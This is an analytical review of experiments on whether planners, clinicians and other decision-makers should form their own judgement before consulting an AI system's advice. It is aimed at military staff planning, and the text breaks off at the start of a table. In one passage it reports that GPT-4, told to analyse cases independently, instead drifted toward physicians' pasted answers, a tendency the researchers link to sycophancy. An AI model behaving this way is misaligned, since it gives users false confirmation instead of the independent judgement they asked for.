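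The earlier experiment was a week-long classified game in May 2025, which the US Army War College's *Issue Papers* describe as the first such game to focus on war plans at the theatre army level. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about terrain and had little memory of earlier exchanges. This kind of guessing may explain the July mistake, since a system that guesses at arithmetic can't reliably assess whether a plan has enough resources, but neither article traces the mistake to this cause.

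GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably produce fewer plans that ignore resources. The staff would still have to catch those that remain, which the players in July had trouble doing.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes a parallel to the team's haste to prompt the model. At the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four planning exercises during 2024–25. They used it mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and were keener to use it outside their own specialty, such as when an artillery officer filled a logistics post. That is sensible when officers need basic facts, but they are also least able to spot a bad answer outside their specialty.

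The same exercises show that model-first drafting isn't inevitable. Students often preferred to ask one another, and specialists working in their own field tended to find the model's output redundant. Chapa and Cantu used surveys and usage records with no comparison group, so their findings describe habits but can't show whether the plans were better or worse.

### Generating ideas after seeing the model's

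The controlled studies use students, designers and paid online volunteers, mostly on small tasks. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing model-first with staff-first work. In that study, 60 people thought of ideas to support a claim about health, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own before the software unlocked it.

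| Measure | Model from the start | Own ideas first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the model's ideas (score) | 0.90 | 0.65 | Clear difference (d = 0.75, p = 0.006) |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | Uncertain (d = 0.49, p = 0.063) |
| Diversity of each person's ideas | Not significantly different | Not significantly different | No clear difference (p = 0.189) |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 | Clear difference (p = 0.001) |
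| Average time | 9 min 35 s | 11 min 51 s | Not tested |

The d in the table is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, and 0.75 is fairly large. But the design explains part of the overlap result, because people who wrote three ideas before seeing any from GPT-4 could not have copied those three. The overlap score also rises with the number of suggestions a person requested, even if no single suggestion is closer to their text, and people who had GPT-4 from the start may have requested more.

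Qin and colleagues say in their summary that early use of the model reduced the number of original ideas, a stronger claim than their test of quantity supports. They also did not rate the quality of the ideas. People who began with the model felt less ownership of what they had written. This result may apply best to a staff, because officers have to brief and defend their course of action.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 people with some design experience 20 minutes to sketch characters for a chatbot, and showed them all the same example character with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked unaided, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could use the image generator Midjourney. The Midjourney group copied more of the example's features. Converted back into features, the statistical estimates come to about five of the 14 per sketch, compared with about three for people working unaided.

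Google Images had nearly the same effect, so the study does not show a problem specific to AI. The Midjourney group also produced fewer and less varied sketches on average, but the plausible ranges for both differences include zero. The loss of originality was small, about three points on a 100-point scale. The participants fixated on an example the researchers had drawn, while a staff would be fixating on the model's own plan, although the researchers report that some participants' attention shifted from the example to the generator's images.

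*Inkspire* (2025) describes the findings on generative AI and design fixation as contradictory, with some research suggesting that the tools help people reach new ideas.

Seeing the model's plan first seems to affect individuals and groups differently. *FocusGen* (2026) cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative output but made different users' ideas more alike. If a staff splits into teams to write separate courses of action and every team starts by prompting the same model, the commander may receive several polished versions of the same plan.

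Seeing a good example first also has benefits. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises studies of online design contests. When entrants could see the leading submissions, average quality was higher and originality was much lower than in blind contests. A commander with very little time may prefer one sound, conventional COA to three original ones of mixed quality. Model-first drafting could be a reasonable choice in that case, provided the model's plan is sound.

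### Catching a wrong suggestion

When a staff starts from a model's COA, much depends on whether it notices when the COA is wrong. Some evidence comes from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

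Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were correct only 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have scored without suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 30 per cent of the later suggestions wrong, so that rate doesn't show how often a real system fails.

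How often people catch an AI's errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures and planted the errors. Participants caught 82 per cent of slips such as a confused digit, and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. When the number was in the table but broke the rules for what should count, they caught 31 per cent. The 31 per cent probably rests on a single hard table, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

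The errors in military tests follow a similar pattern. A course of action can call for an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, or exceed its resources, while naming only real units and real places, so a reviewer has to know the relevant rule to see the fault.

Beck and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, although they had expected first impressions to matter. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. People who were sceptical of AI did catch more errors than enthusiasts. All the participants saw suggestions, so the experiment measures how well people check them and cannot show how much better or worse they would have done unaided.

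Evidence from real clinics is somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians whose consultations had a chatbot's support with notes from physicians who worked without it. A program could barely tell the two sets apart, and they showed no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could miss a few cases in which bad advice changed a decision, and those cases matter most in a military plan.

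Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and that half marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the other half did. Overall accuracy barely changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Rejecting a model's plan takes a staff far more work than typing in one number. On the eight-hour schedule, a staff that accepts the model's COA can go straight on to the war game, while one that rejects it has to find most of another 96 minutes to write its own.

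## Does drafting first protect the staff's judgement?

A staff that has written its own course of action can reject the model's plan without starting again. It is less clear whether drafting first also makes officers better judges of that plan, and nobody seems to have tested this on a military staff. In experiments with radiologists, physicians and online volunteers, people who had to think before seeing an AI system's answer tended to resist more of its mistakes, but they also took less of its good advice, and their overall accuracy was about the same.

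### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" when the doctor stops to reconsider, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative diagnosis. These steps apply at the moment of decision, unlike a course that warns doctors about bias in general.

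Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each recommendation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of the system's competence. People who do this will follow wrong advice from a system they consider competent, even when the advice comes with an explanation.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. The researchers scripted the "AI" and made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Each participant worked under two of several conditions:

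- No AI: the participant answered unaided.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared at once.
- Uncertainty: the same, with the AI's confidence added when it was unsure.
- On demand: the participant had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Update: the participant committed to an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.

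The last of these most resembles staff-first drafting. The researchers grouped the last three as forcing functions and compared them with the two conditions that showed the suggestion immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
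| Best complete answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing functions cut overreliance, meaning following the AI when it was wrong, from 64 to 48 per cent. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions, so the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the performance lost to the bad advice. They made no difference to performance over all the questions, so they must have lowered it on the questions where the AI was right. On those questions, people with a forcing function found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once (both figures are worked back from rounded averages).

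The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Among people who scored high, forcing functions cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. Among low scorers it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, a drop that could be chance. High scorers trusted and preferred the forcing functions less than the simpler designs, while low scorers rated both about the same. If a commander orders a first draft, the officers who benefit most may therefore also complain most.

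This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its scripted AI, unlike a language model, could not answer a question, cite a regulation or rewrite its proposal after an objection.

### Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's findings

The participants in the meal experiment were amateurs at the task, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis.

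The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent for those who had judged first. Anchoring was clearest at the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20 per cent of findings as present when the AI's confidence was just under 60 per cent and 48 per cent when it was just over. For those who had judged first, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The X-rays just below and just above the threshold were presumably much alike, so most of the extra jump among radiologists who saw the AI from the start came from the flag.

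Overall accuracy was 91 per cent for the radiologists who saw the AI first and 90 per cent for those who judged first, a difference the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI alone scored 94 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree:

| | Saw the AI at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
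| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these figures are right, judging first gains four points when the AI is wrong and loses two when it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The four-point gain is within the margin of error and the threshold applies only to dog X-rays, but the same reasoning holds for plans. Drafting first helps more with a tool that is often wrong, as one in the Air Force's DASH 2 was, than with the best tool in DASH 3.

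Anchoring was also weaker where the stakes were higher. The two groups were almost level, at 67 and 65 per cent, for flagged findings that needed immediate care, compared with 76 and 65 per cent for the other flagged findings. The researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive. Staff officers may likewise examine the main effort closely and accept the model's minor choices with little scrutiny.

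Radiologists who judged each image before consulting the AI took no longer than the other group, with a median of 139 seconds per image against 152. They still rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7 against 4.2), and they called it useful on 17 per cent of images against 36 per cent.

### Physicians working with a language model

The best trial of whether to consult a language model before or after working alone is *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. This is closer to planning than ticking off findings on an X-ray, because the answers depend on one another and the physicians have to produce them.

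Twenty-seven physicians used the model from the start. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary reference works, pasted them into the model, read its assessment and its comparison of the two, and then kept or changed their answers.

The physicians who wrote first scored 75 per cent before they saw the model's assessment and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who began with the model scored 85 per cent, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The model alone averaged 87 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts a doctor acts on, the physicians who began with the model scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. Everett and colleagues chose this as a secondary measure, so it deserves less weight than the overall score, but it is still the best available evidence against drafting first.

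One reason may be that the model outperformed the physicians, so anything that brought them closer to its answers was likely to help. Another is that the physicians' drafts changed what the model wrote. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the physician's unaided diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when it had not seen them, and in 48 per cent when the physician had pasted them in. For next steps, the figures were 24 and 52 per cent.

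The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A staff that pastes in its own COA and asks for an independent alternative may get back a version of its own plan and take the agreement as confirmation. The simplest precaution is to have the model write its COA from the higher headquarters' order alone and show it the staff's draft afterwards, if at all.

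The comparison of overlap was made after the trial, when the researcher running the sessions noticed the pattern in the transcripts, and the sample was small. The figures are from the June 2025 preprint, and *npj Digital Medicine* published a version in 2026.

There is less evidence on generating ideas. The closest test remains the study by Qin and colleagues, in which writing first reduced the overlap with GPT-4's ideas. *FlexMind* (2025), which describes a tool for creative work with language models, cites earlier studies to report that people tend to accept AI suggestions too readily and consider them only superficially. It did not vary whether the person or the model went first.

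### Questions and warnings instead of a draft

Because writing a first draft takes time, researchers have also tried quicker ways of making people think, such as having the model ask questions instead of giving answers. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, tested this in August 2025 with a final sample of 3,793 adults in the UK and US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI, one could click to consult a chatbot, and one had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A "reflective" group also had to send a message, but its chatbot was instructed to ask questions that would help people reach their own conclusions.

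In the anchoring task, participants first said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, a figure BIT told them was random. Then they estimated the number, which is about 9,900. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among people given the higher figure, an anchoring index of nearly 0.5. Among people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was only about 2,000. The reflective chatbot reduced the 24,000 difference by only about 4,000, which was not statistically significant.

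The ordinary chatbot probably did better because the question had a known answer that it could supply. A COA has no such answer. The random figure also came from the questionnaire, not the chatbot, so the task didn't test anchoring on a model's own proposal. None of the groups had to commit to an estimate before consulting the chatbot. The result suggests only that a model that asks good questions may do little by itself to counter anchoring.

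Even this is uncertain, because many people did not finish the survey. In the group without AI, 94 per cent finished, compared with 65 per cent in the reflective group, and those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions some of the anchoring results could shrink substantially or reverse.

Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a registered trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on an average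 across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is better than any from the trials of order, and it required no draft. But the trial did not compare the cues with drafting first, and it can't show which of the two cues caused the result. Other models can also probably spot planted errors more easily than the errors a model makes naturally, which they may share. For example, a COA that ignores a local fuel shortage could get a green light from all three models.

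### Clinging to the draft, faking it or dropping it

People who have written their own plan may refuse to give it up. After seeing the AI's diagnoses, the eight radiologists who judged first changed 70 of their own 10,560, which was about 5 per cent of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of those cases, so the radiologists rejected a lot of good advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and they cite research on sunk costs and on people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

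The physicians in the GPT-4 trial were much more willing to change their answers. After they read the model's assessment, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The X-ray tool supplied only a flag and a percentage, while GPT-4 wrote out its reasons and compared them with the physician's. That probably explains some of the difference, which is encouraging for staffs, since they would also be reading a written argument.

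But a COA takes far more work than an X-ray reading, so officers may be more attached to it. In a BIT test of sunk costs, participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and that a better room had then become available free. People who had paid in full were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid only a small deposit. Among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The reflective chatbot made no significant difference. The drop-outs affect this result as well, but it suggests that plain advice can weaken people's attachment to an earlier choice.

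Officers who see the draft as a formality may write only a token one. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. In the GPT-4 trial, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to write first departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers, and none of the 27 in the other group did. This was in a paid, one-hour session with a facilitator present. Staff officers can't drop out as BIT's participants did, but a tired planner can sketch the obvious frontal attack in five minutes and wait for the model, which would satisfy a "draft first" rule but do very little to protect the planner's judgement.

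The opposite of clinging is to abandon a sound draft as soon as the model disagrees. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' unaided answers with the answers they gave with a language model's help. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The change depended heavily on whether the model's answer came with a source that the physicians judged to support it:

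| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 92% | 35% |

The physicians gave up their own correct answers about two times in three when the wrong advice came with a citation. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and wrong answers that have a plausible source may be harder to reject even without the citation. Still, this is the most worrying result for staff-first drafting, because a military model can easily attach a real paragraph of doctrine to a plan that is wrong for the ground. In the War College game of 18 July 2025, the player who deferred to the machine did so without a citation.

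### The policy exercise of 1 July 2025

Drafting first can also fail because the staff and the model miss the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists on their basic course developed US policy positions in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's initial recommendation, so they had evidently not just copied it. But neither they nor the model raised Taiwan at any point in the exercise. The lead facilitator noticed the gap and said students had been missing Taiwan since it became less prominent in the news.

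Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not have inferred its relevance, because it reasons from patterns in earlier data and cannot infer anything without precedent. This seems too strong, since the model had very probably learned from some of the many publications about Taiwan and China. A simpler explanation is that it answered the question it was given, using a scenario that left Taiwan out. The account does not mention anyone asking the model which regional interests the proposal had missed, and that prompt might well have led it to mention Taiwan.

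In the War College exercise, a second look did not fill the gap. Independent judgements help most when their errors differ, and the students and the model had started from the same text. When a staff and a model both work from the higher headquarters' order, an omission in the order can likewise carry into both plans. The person who caught the gap at the War College had watched earlier classes do the same exercise, and so knew something that was in neither the scenario nor the model's answer.

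The exercise is an anecdote, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not make clear whether the students wrote anything before consulting the model, so it can't show that drafting first fails. It shows only that having two opinions doesn't guarantee a complete one. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves want planners to think a problem through before putting it to a model, and they warn that AI will otherwise entrench the gaps in people's thinking.

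### From one person's answer to a team's plan

In all the trials described here that compared answering before and after seeing advice, people worked alone, and in most they chose an answer that the researchers could mark right or wrong. Some staff officers face much the same situation as the radiologists, such as an intelligence officer judging whether a bridge will carry tanks or a fires officer picking a weapon for a target. Writing down an answer first should reduce anchoring in those judgements, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in a headquarters.

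The model's drift towards the user's answer should carry over to a team even more directly, because it depends on the text the model has read, regardless of who wrote it. Newer models may drift less than GPT-4 did. A staff can check its own model in a few minutes by submitting the same order with and without a draft course of action and comparing the results.

The findings on accuracy are much harder to apply to military planning, because a course of action has no answer key and a staff can accept the model's main effort while rejecting its timings. The trial whose task most resembled planning found no overall benefit from writing first, but its model clearly outperformed physicians working without it. If an experienced staff plans better than its model, anchoring on the model would do more harm and drafting first should help more. No published test shows whether a brigade staff in 2026 plans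 better than its model.

Teams might also behave differently from individuals. When several officers have built a course of action together, each knows some of the reasons behind it, and one of them may object when a colleague defers to the model. But they may also unite to defend a sketch because the chief of plans drew it.

Whether or not drafting first has any of these effects, the commander can compare the written draft with the final plan, see which decisions changed after the model's proposal arrived, and ask the staff why they made each change.

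## Does time pressure change the case for drafting first?

The trials with radiologists and physicians compared judging first with seeing advice first, but not hurried people with unhurried ones. Time pressure seems to make people follow a machine's bad advice more often when they see it at once, which favors drafting first. But it also makes their unaided work worse, which weakens the case. In the closest experiment with a language model, people with too little time did better when they could use the model from the start than when they had to wait for it.

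### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample has too few tumour cells. Experts often disagree about the percentage because it is hard to judge by eye.

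Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a program that detects and counts cells, not a language model. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, and these errors were not planted for the study.

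The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts each person's final estimate from their own estimate two weeks earlier and the AI's estimate. The equation gives each of the two a weight:

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the person's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Suppose a pathologist gave two images the same first estimate, but the AI's figure for one of them was ten points higher. With a weight of 0.41, the pathologist's final estimate for that image would be about 4.1 points higher. With the countdown, it would be about 4.8 points higher, a difference of 0.7 of a point.

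Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two columns separately and did not test whether the weights differed. They did test a version of the weight on advice, which measures how far people move from their own answer towards the one they are offered. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, reports 0.49 and 0.55, but it appears to use the same 560 judgements, so it isn't independent confirmation.

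Both measures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no pathologist made a second estimate without it. People who judge an image twice give somewhat different answers. When the second answer is closer to the truth, it will usually be closer to a reasonably good AI's figure too, even if the person ignored the AI. The countdown also raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points. A less reliable first estimate is a poorer guide to the final one, so the equation would shift weight from the person to the AI even if hurried pathologists treated the AI the same way.

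The pathologists may also have been sensible to rely on the AI more when hurried, because the best weight on advice grows with a person's own errors. If the AI and an unhurried pathologist were equally accurate, with independent errors, the best weight on the AI would be 0.50. If the pathologist's errors were 13 per cent larger, as they were under the countdown, it would be 0.56. These weights are illustrative, but the increase is about the size the researchers measured. On average, the AI reduced the error to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

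The AI also did some harm. One common form of DNA sequencing needs samples with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7 per cent), a pathologist first put the sample on the correct side of that line, then followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI corrected a pathologist's mistake. Half of the 38 harmful changes happened under the countdown, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The average error in those cases was larger under the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with only 19 cases in each group, this could easily be chance.

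For a staff, the result means that forming a view first does not stop the final answer from moving a long way towards the machine's. But the pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier and seem not to have had those estimates in front of them. A staff that keeps its draft in view can compare it directly with the model's plan, which should make the draft harder to forget. However, it can't average two plans as a pathologist can average two percentages.

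### Judging first costs more against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured both speed and accuracy. Online participants played doctors to sick aliens and used invented rules to find the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but weaker one (worth half marks) 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time.

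In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if they had answered before seeing the AI's advice. The timer turned red when they ran over, but they could keep working.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
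|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown at once | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Answered first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Without the timer, answering first reduced the share of poor advice that people followed by only five points, which could be due to chance. With the timer, it reduced that share by 15 points, a statistically significant difference. This is the best evidence that answering first protects people more when they are in a hurry.

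It raised their measured accuracy by only two points, though, which was within the margin of error. A 15-point drop in following poor advice could have raised accuracy by only four or five points, because poor advice came up on 40 per cent of the aliens and half of it still earned half marks.

Under the timer, answering first also took 14 seconds longer per alien, about a third more. At those average speeds, people who saw the AI at once would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and people who answered first about 22, so the first group would get far more of them right. Without the timer, answering first took only three seconds longer. A staff makes one plan rather than treating a queue of patients, but time spent on a draft still leaves less for other work, such as the war game.

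An earlier experiment by the same team gave weaker results. The 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and the timer did not clearly increase overreliance or reduce unaided accuracy. People who had worked against the timer kept up their pace in later untimed blocks, which probably made its effect harder to detect.

Some people benefited from answering first much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under the timer, the half who followed it most scored 55 per cent when they saw the AI's advice at once and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other half mostly just took longer when they answered first. The team found this by exploring its data afterwards, so it needs confirming, but how often people followed poor advice in the first half of a session did predict how often they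 followed it in the second.

### Too little time to draft or too little time to compare

People can be rushed while forming their own view or later, while weighing an AI's advice against it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied the two separately, using spatial reasoning problems and tasks in which people estimated how many things they saw. Everyone answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of cutting the time for that first answer varied by task. People with more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, though in general people tended to stick to their first answers.

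On this evidence, a staff that drafts until the last few minutes and then glances at the model's course of action would probably keep its own plan, whether or not the model's was better. Critics of military AI worry most about the opposite, that staffs will defer to the model too readily. The evidence also seems to contradict the pathology study, in which hurried people moved further towards the AI's figure. This may be because the pathologists were timed while they looked at the image again with the AI's figure already showing, while the people in Cao and colleagues' experiment had just committed to an answer.

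That explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. In the alien puzzles, people who had answered first followed slightly more poor advice under the timer. Rosbach and colleagues also cite two older experiments, one in which time limits increased people's dependence on automation and one in which they reduced it.

### Ten minutes or thirty with a language model

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 online participants a task more like staff work. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if the city dropped its lawsuits. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a trade union's resolution and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had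 to write an essay justifying their decision.

People in an untimed pilot took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers set limits of 10 minutes (too little) and 30 minutes (plenty). Participants had access to GPT-4o, with all the documents already loaded, for the first third of their time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for faults such as invented facts.

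| When people could use the model | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third only | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, both groups that had the model from the start clearly beat the group that had to wait for it. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. Zhi and colleagues say in their abstract that early access impaired performance when time was sufficient, which is a stronger claim than those comparisons support. The overall pattern, in which the effect of access depended on the time available, was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

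Under the short time limit, the people who had to wait worked alone for 6 minutes 40 seconds and then had 3 minutes 20 seconds with the model. Of that group, 38 per cent reported making little or no use of the model, which fits the finding that people without time to compare tend to ignore advice. Under the long limit they had 20 minutes alone, as long as the pilot group had needed for the whole task. Working alone first therefore looked good only when people had enough time alone to more or less finish. A staff may find it useful to compare the time it has with the time it normally needs to write a course of action unaided. Nobody tested time alone between a third of the time needed to finish unaided and all of it.

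A longer time limit did little for people who started with the model. Compared with those who had 10 minutes, they produced almost no additional arguments beyond the ones the model had given them, while people who started alone produced about two more. People who started with the model also went back to the documents less often while writing.

Late access to the model also helped people with the longer time limit write less one-sided essays than those who worked alone throughout, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour during the final ten minutes, and all of these also appeared in the model's answers. A staff might get the same benefit by asking the model for the best case against its draft.

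The participants were members of the public working alone, and the scoring counted arguments without judging whether the decision was right. The researchers found no case in their testing where GPT-4o misrepresented a document. The experiment therefore shows what hurried people lose by waiting to consult a reliable model, but it can't show what they might gain by waiting when the model is unreliable.

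A language model may not improve a hurried person's judgement. In an experiment with 348 people making strategic decisions, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026, *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*) found that using a language model gave people a broader but shallower picture of the problem and more information than they could handle. It didn't improve their foresight.

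### More need of protection, or a weaker draft?

On one reading, hurried staffs need their own draft most, because they are most likely to accept a bad plan. The results from the alien puzzles support this. When people saw the AI's advice immediately, the timer raised the share of poor advice they followed from 41 to 59 per cent. Answering first undid most of that increase.

On the other reading, a hurried draft has little value. The timer cut unaided accuracy on the puzzles from 66 to 51 per cent, and the countdown made the pathologists' own estimates worse. In the essay experiment, people who had ten minutes and had to start alone scored lowest. A weak draft gives a staff a poor standard for judging the model's plan, and the time spent writing it leaves less for checking that plan.

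Both can be true, because time pressure may raise the benefit and the cost of drafting together. In the dog X-ray experiment, judging first paid only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. For plans, the equivalent threshold depends on how many points drafting first loses when the model's plan is sound and gains when it is flawed:

break-even rate = loss when sound ÷ (loss when sound + gain when flawed)

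If time pressure doubled the X-ray experiment's loss of 2 points and tripled its gain of 4, the break-even rate would fall from 33 to 25 per cent, and drafting first would be worth more. If it tripled the loss and only doubled the gain, the rate would rise to 43 per cent, and drafting first would be worth less. These multipliers are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the effect of time pressure on the loss and gain for plans.

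An experiment that measured them would decide between the two readings. Staffs would plan the same missions under a short and a long time limit, both of which would include the time for drafting and comparing. Half would draft first and half would start from the model's course of action. The organisers would sometimes plant a serious fault in the model's course of action, such as a fuel requirement the unit could not meet. Judges who did not know which staffs had drafted first would score the final plans. Hurried staffs would have more reason to draft first if the break-even rate fell under the short limit, and less if it rose.

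Swaroop and colleagues tested faulty advice under time pressure, but used puzzles with known answers. Zhi and colleagues used a realistic decision and two time limits, but did not plant faults in the advice. No study seems to have combined faulty advice, time pressure and a realistic decision, whether with soldiers or with other participants.

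## Where in the process can the staff's own draft go, and how small can it be?

A staff can write down its own ideas at several points before it sees a model's course of action (COA), and the draft can be anything from one commander's notes to three finished COAs. A ten-minute sketch of the main choices may give much of the protection of a full draft, because experienced planners seem to make those choices early. The evidence for a short draft comes mostly from research in the 1990s and 2000s on how skilled officers plan. Nobody appears to have compared drafts of different sizes in a military staff.

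### Five places for the draft

| Where the draft goes | What people write before they see the model's COA | What it protects best | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
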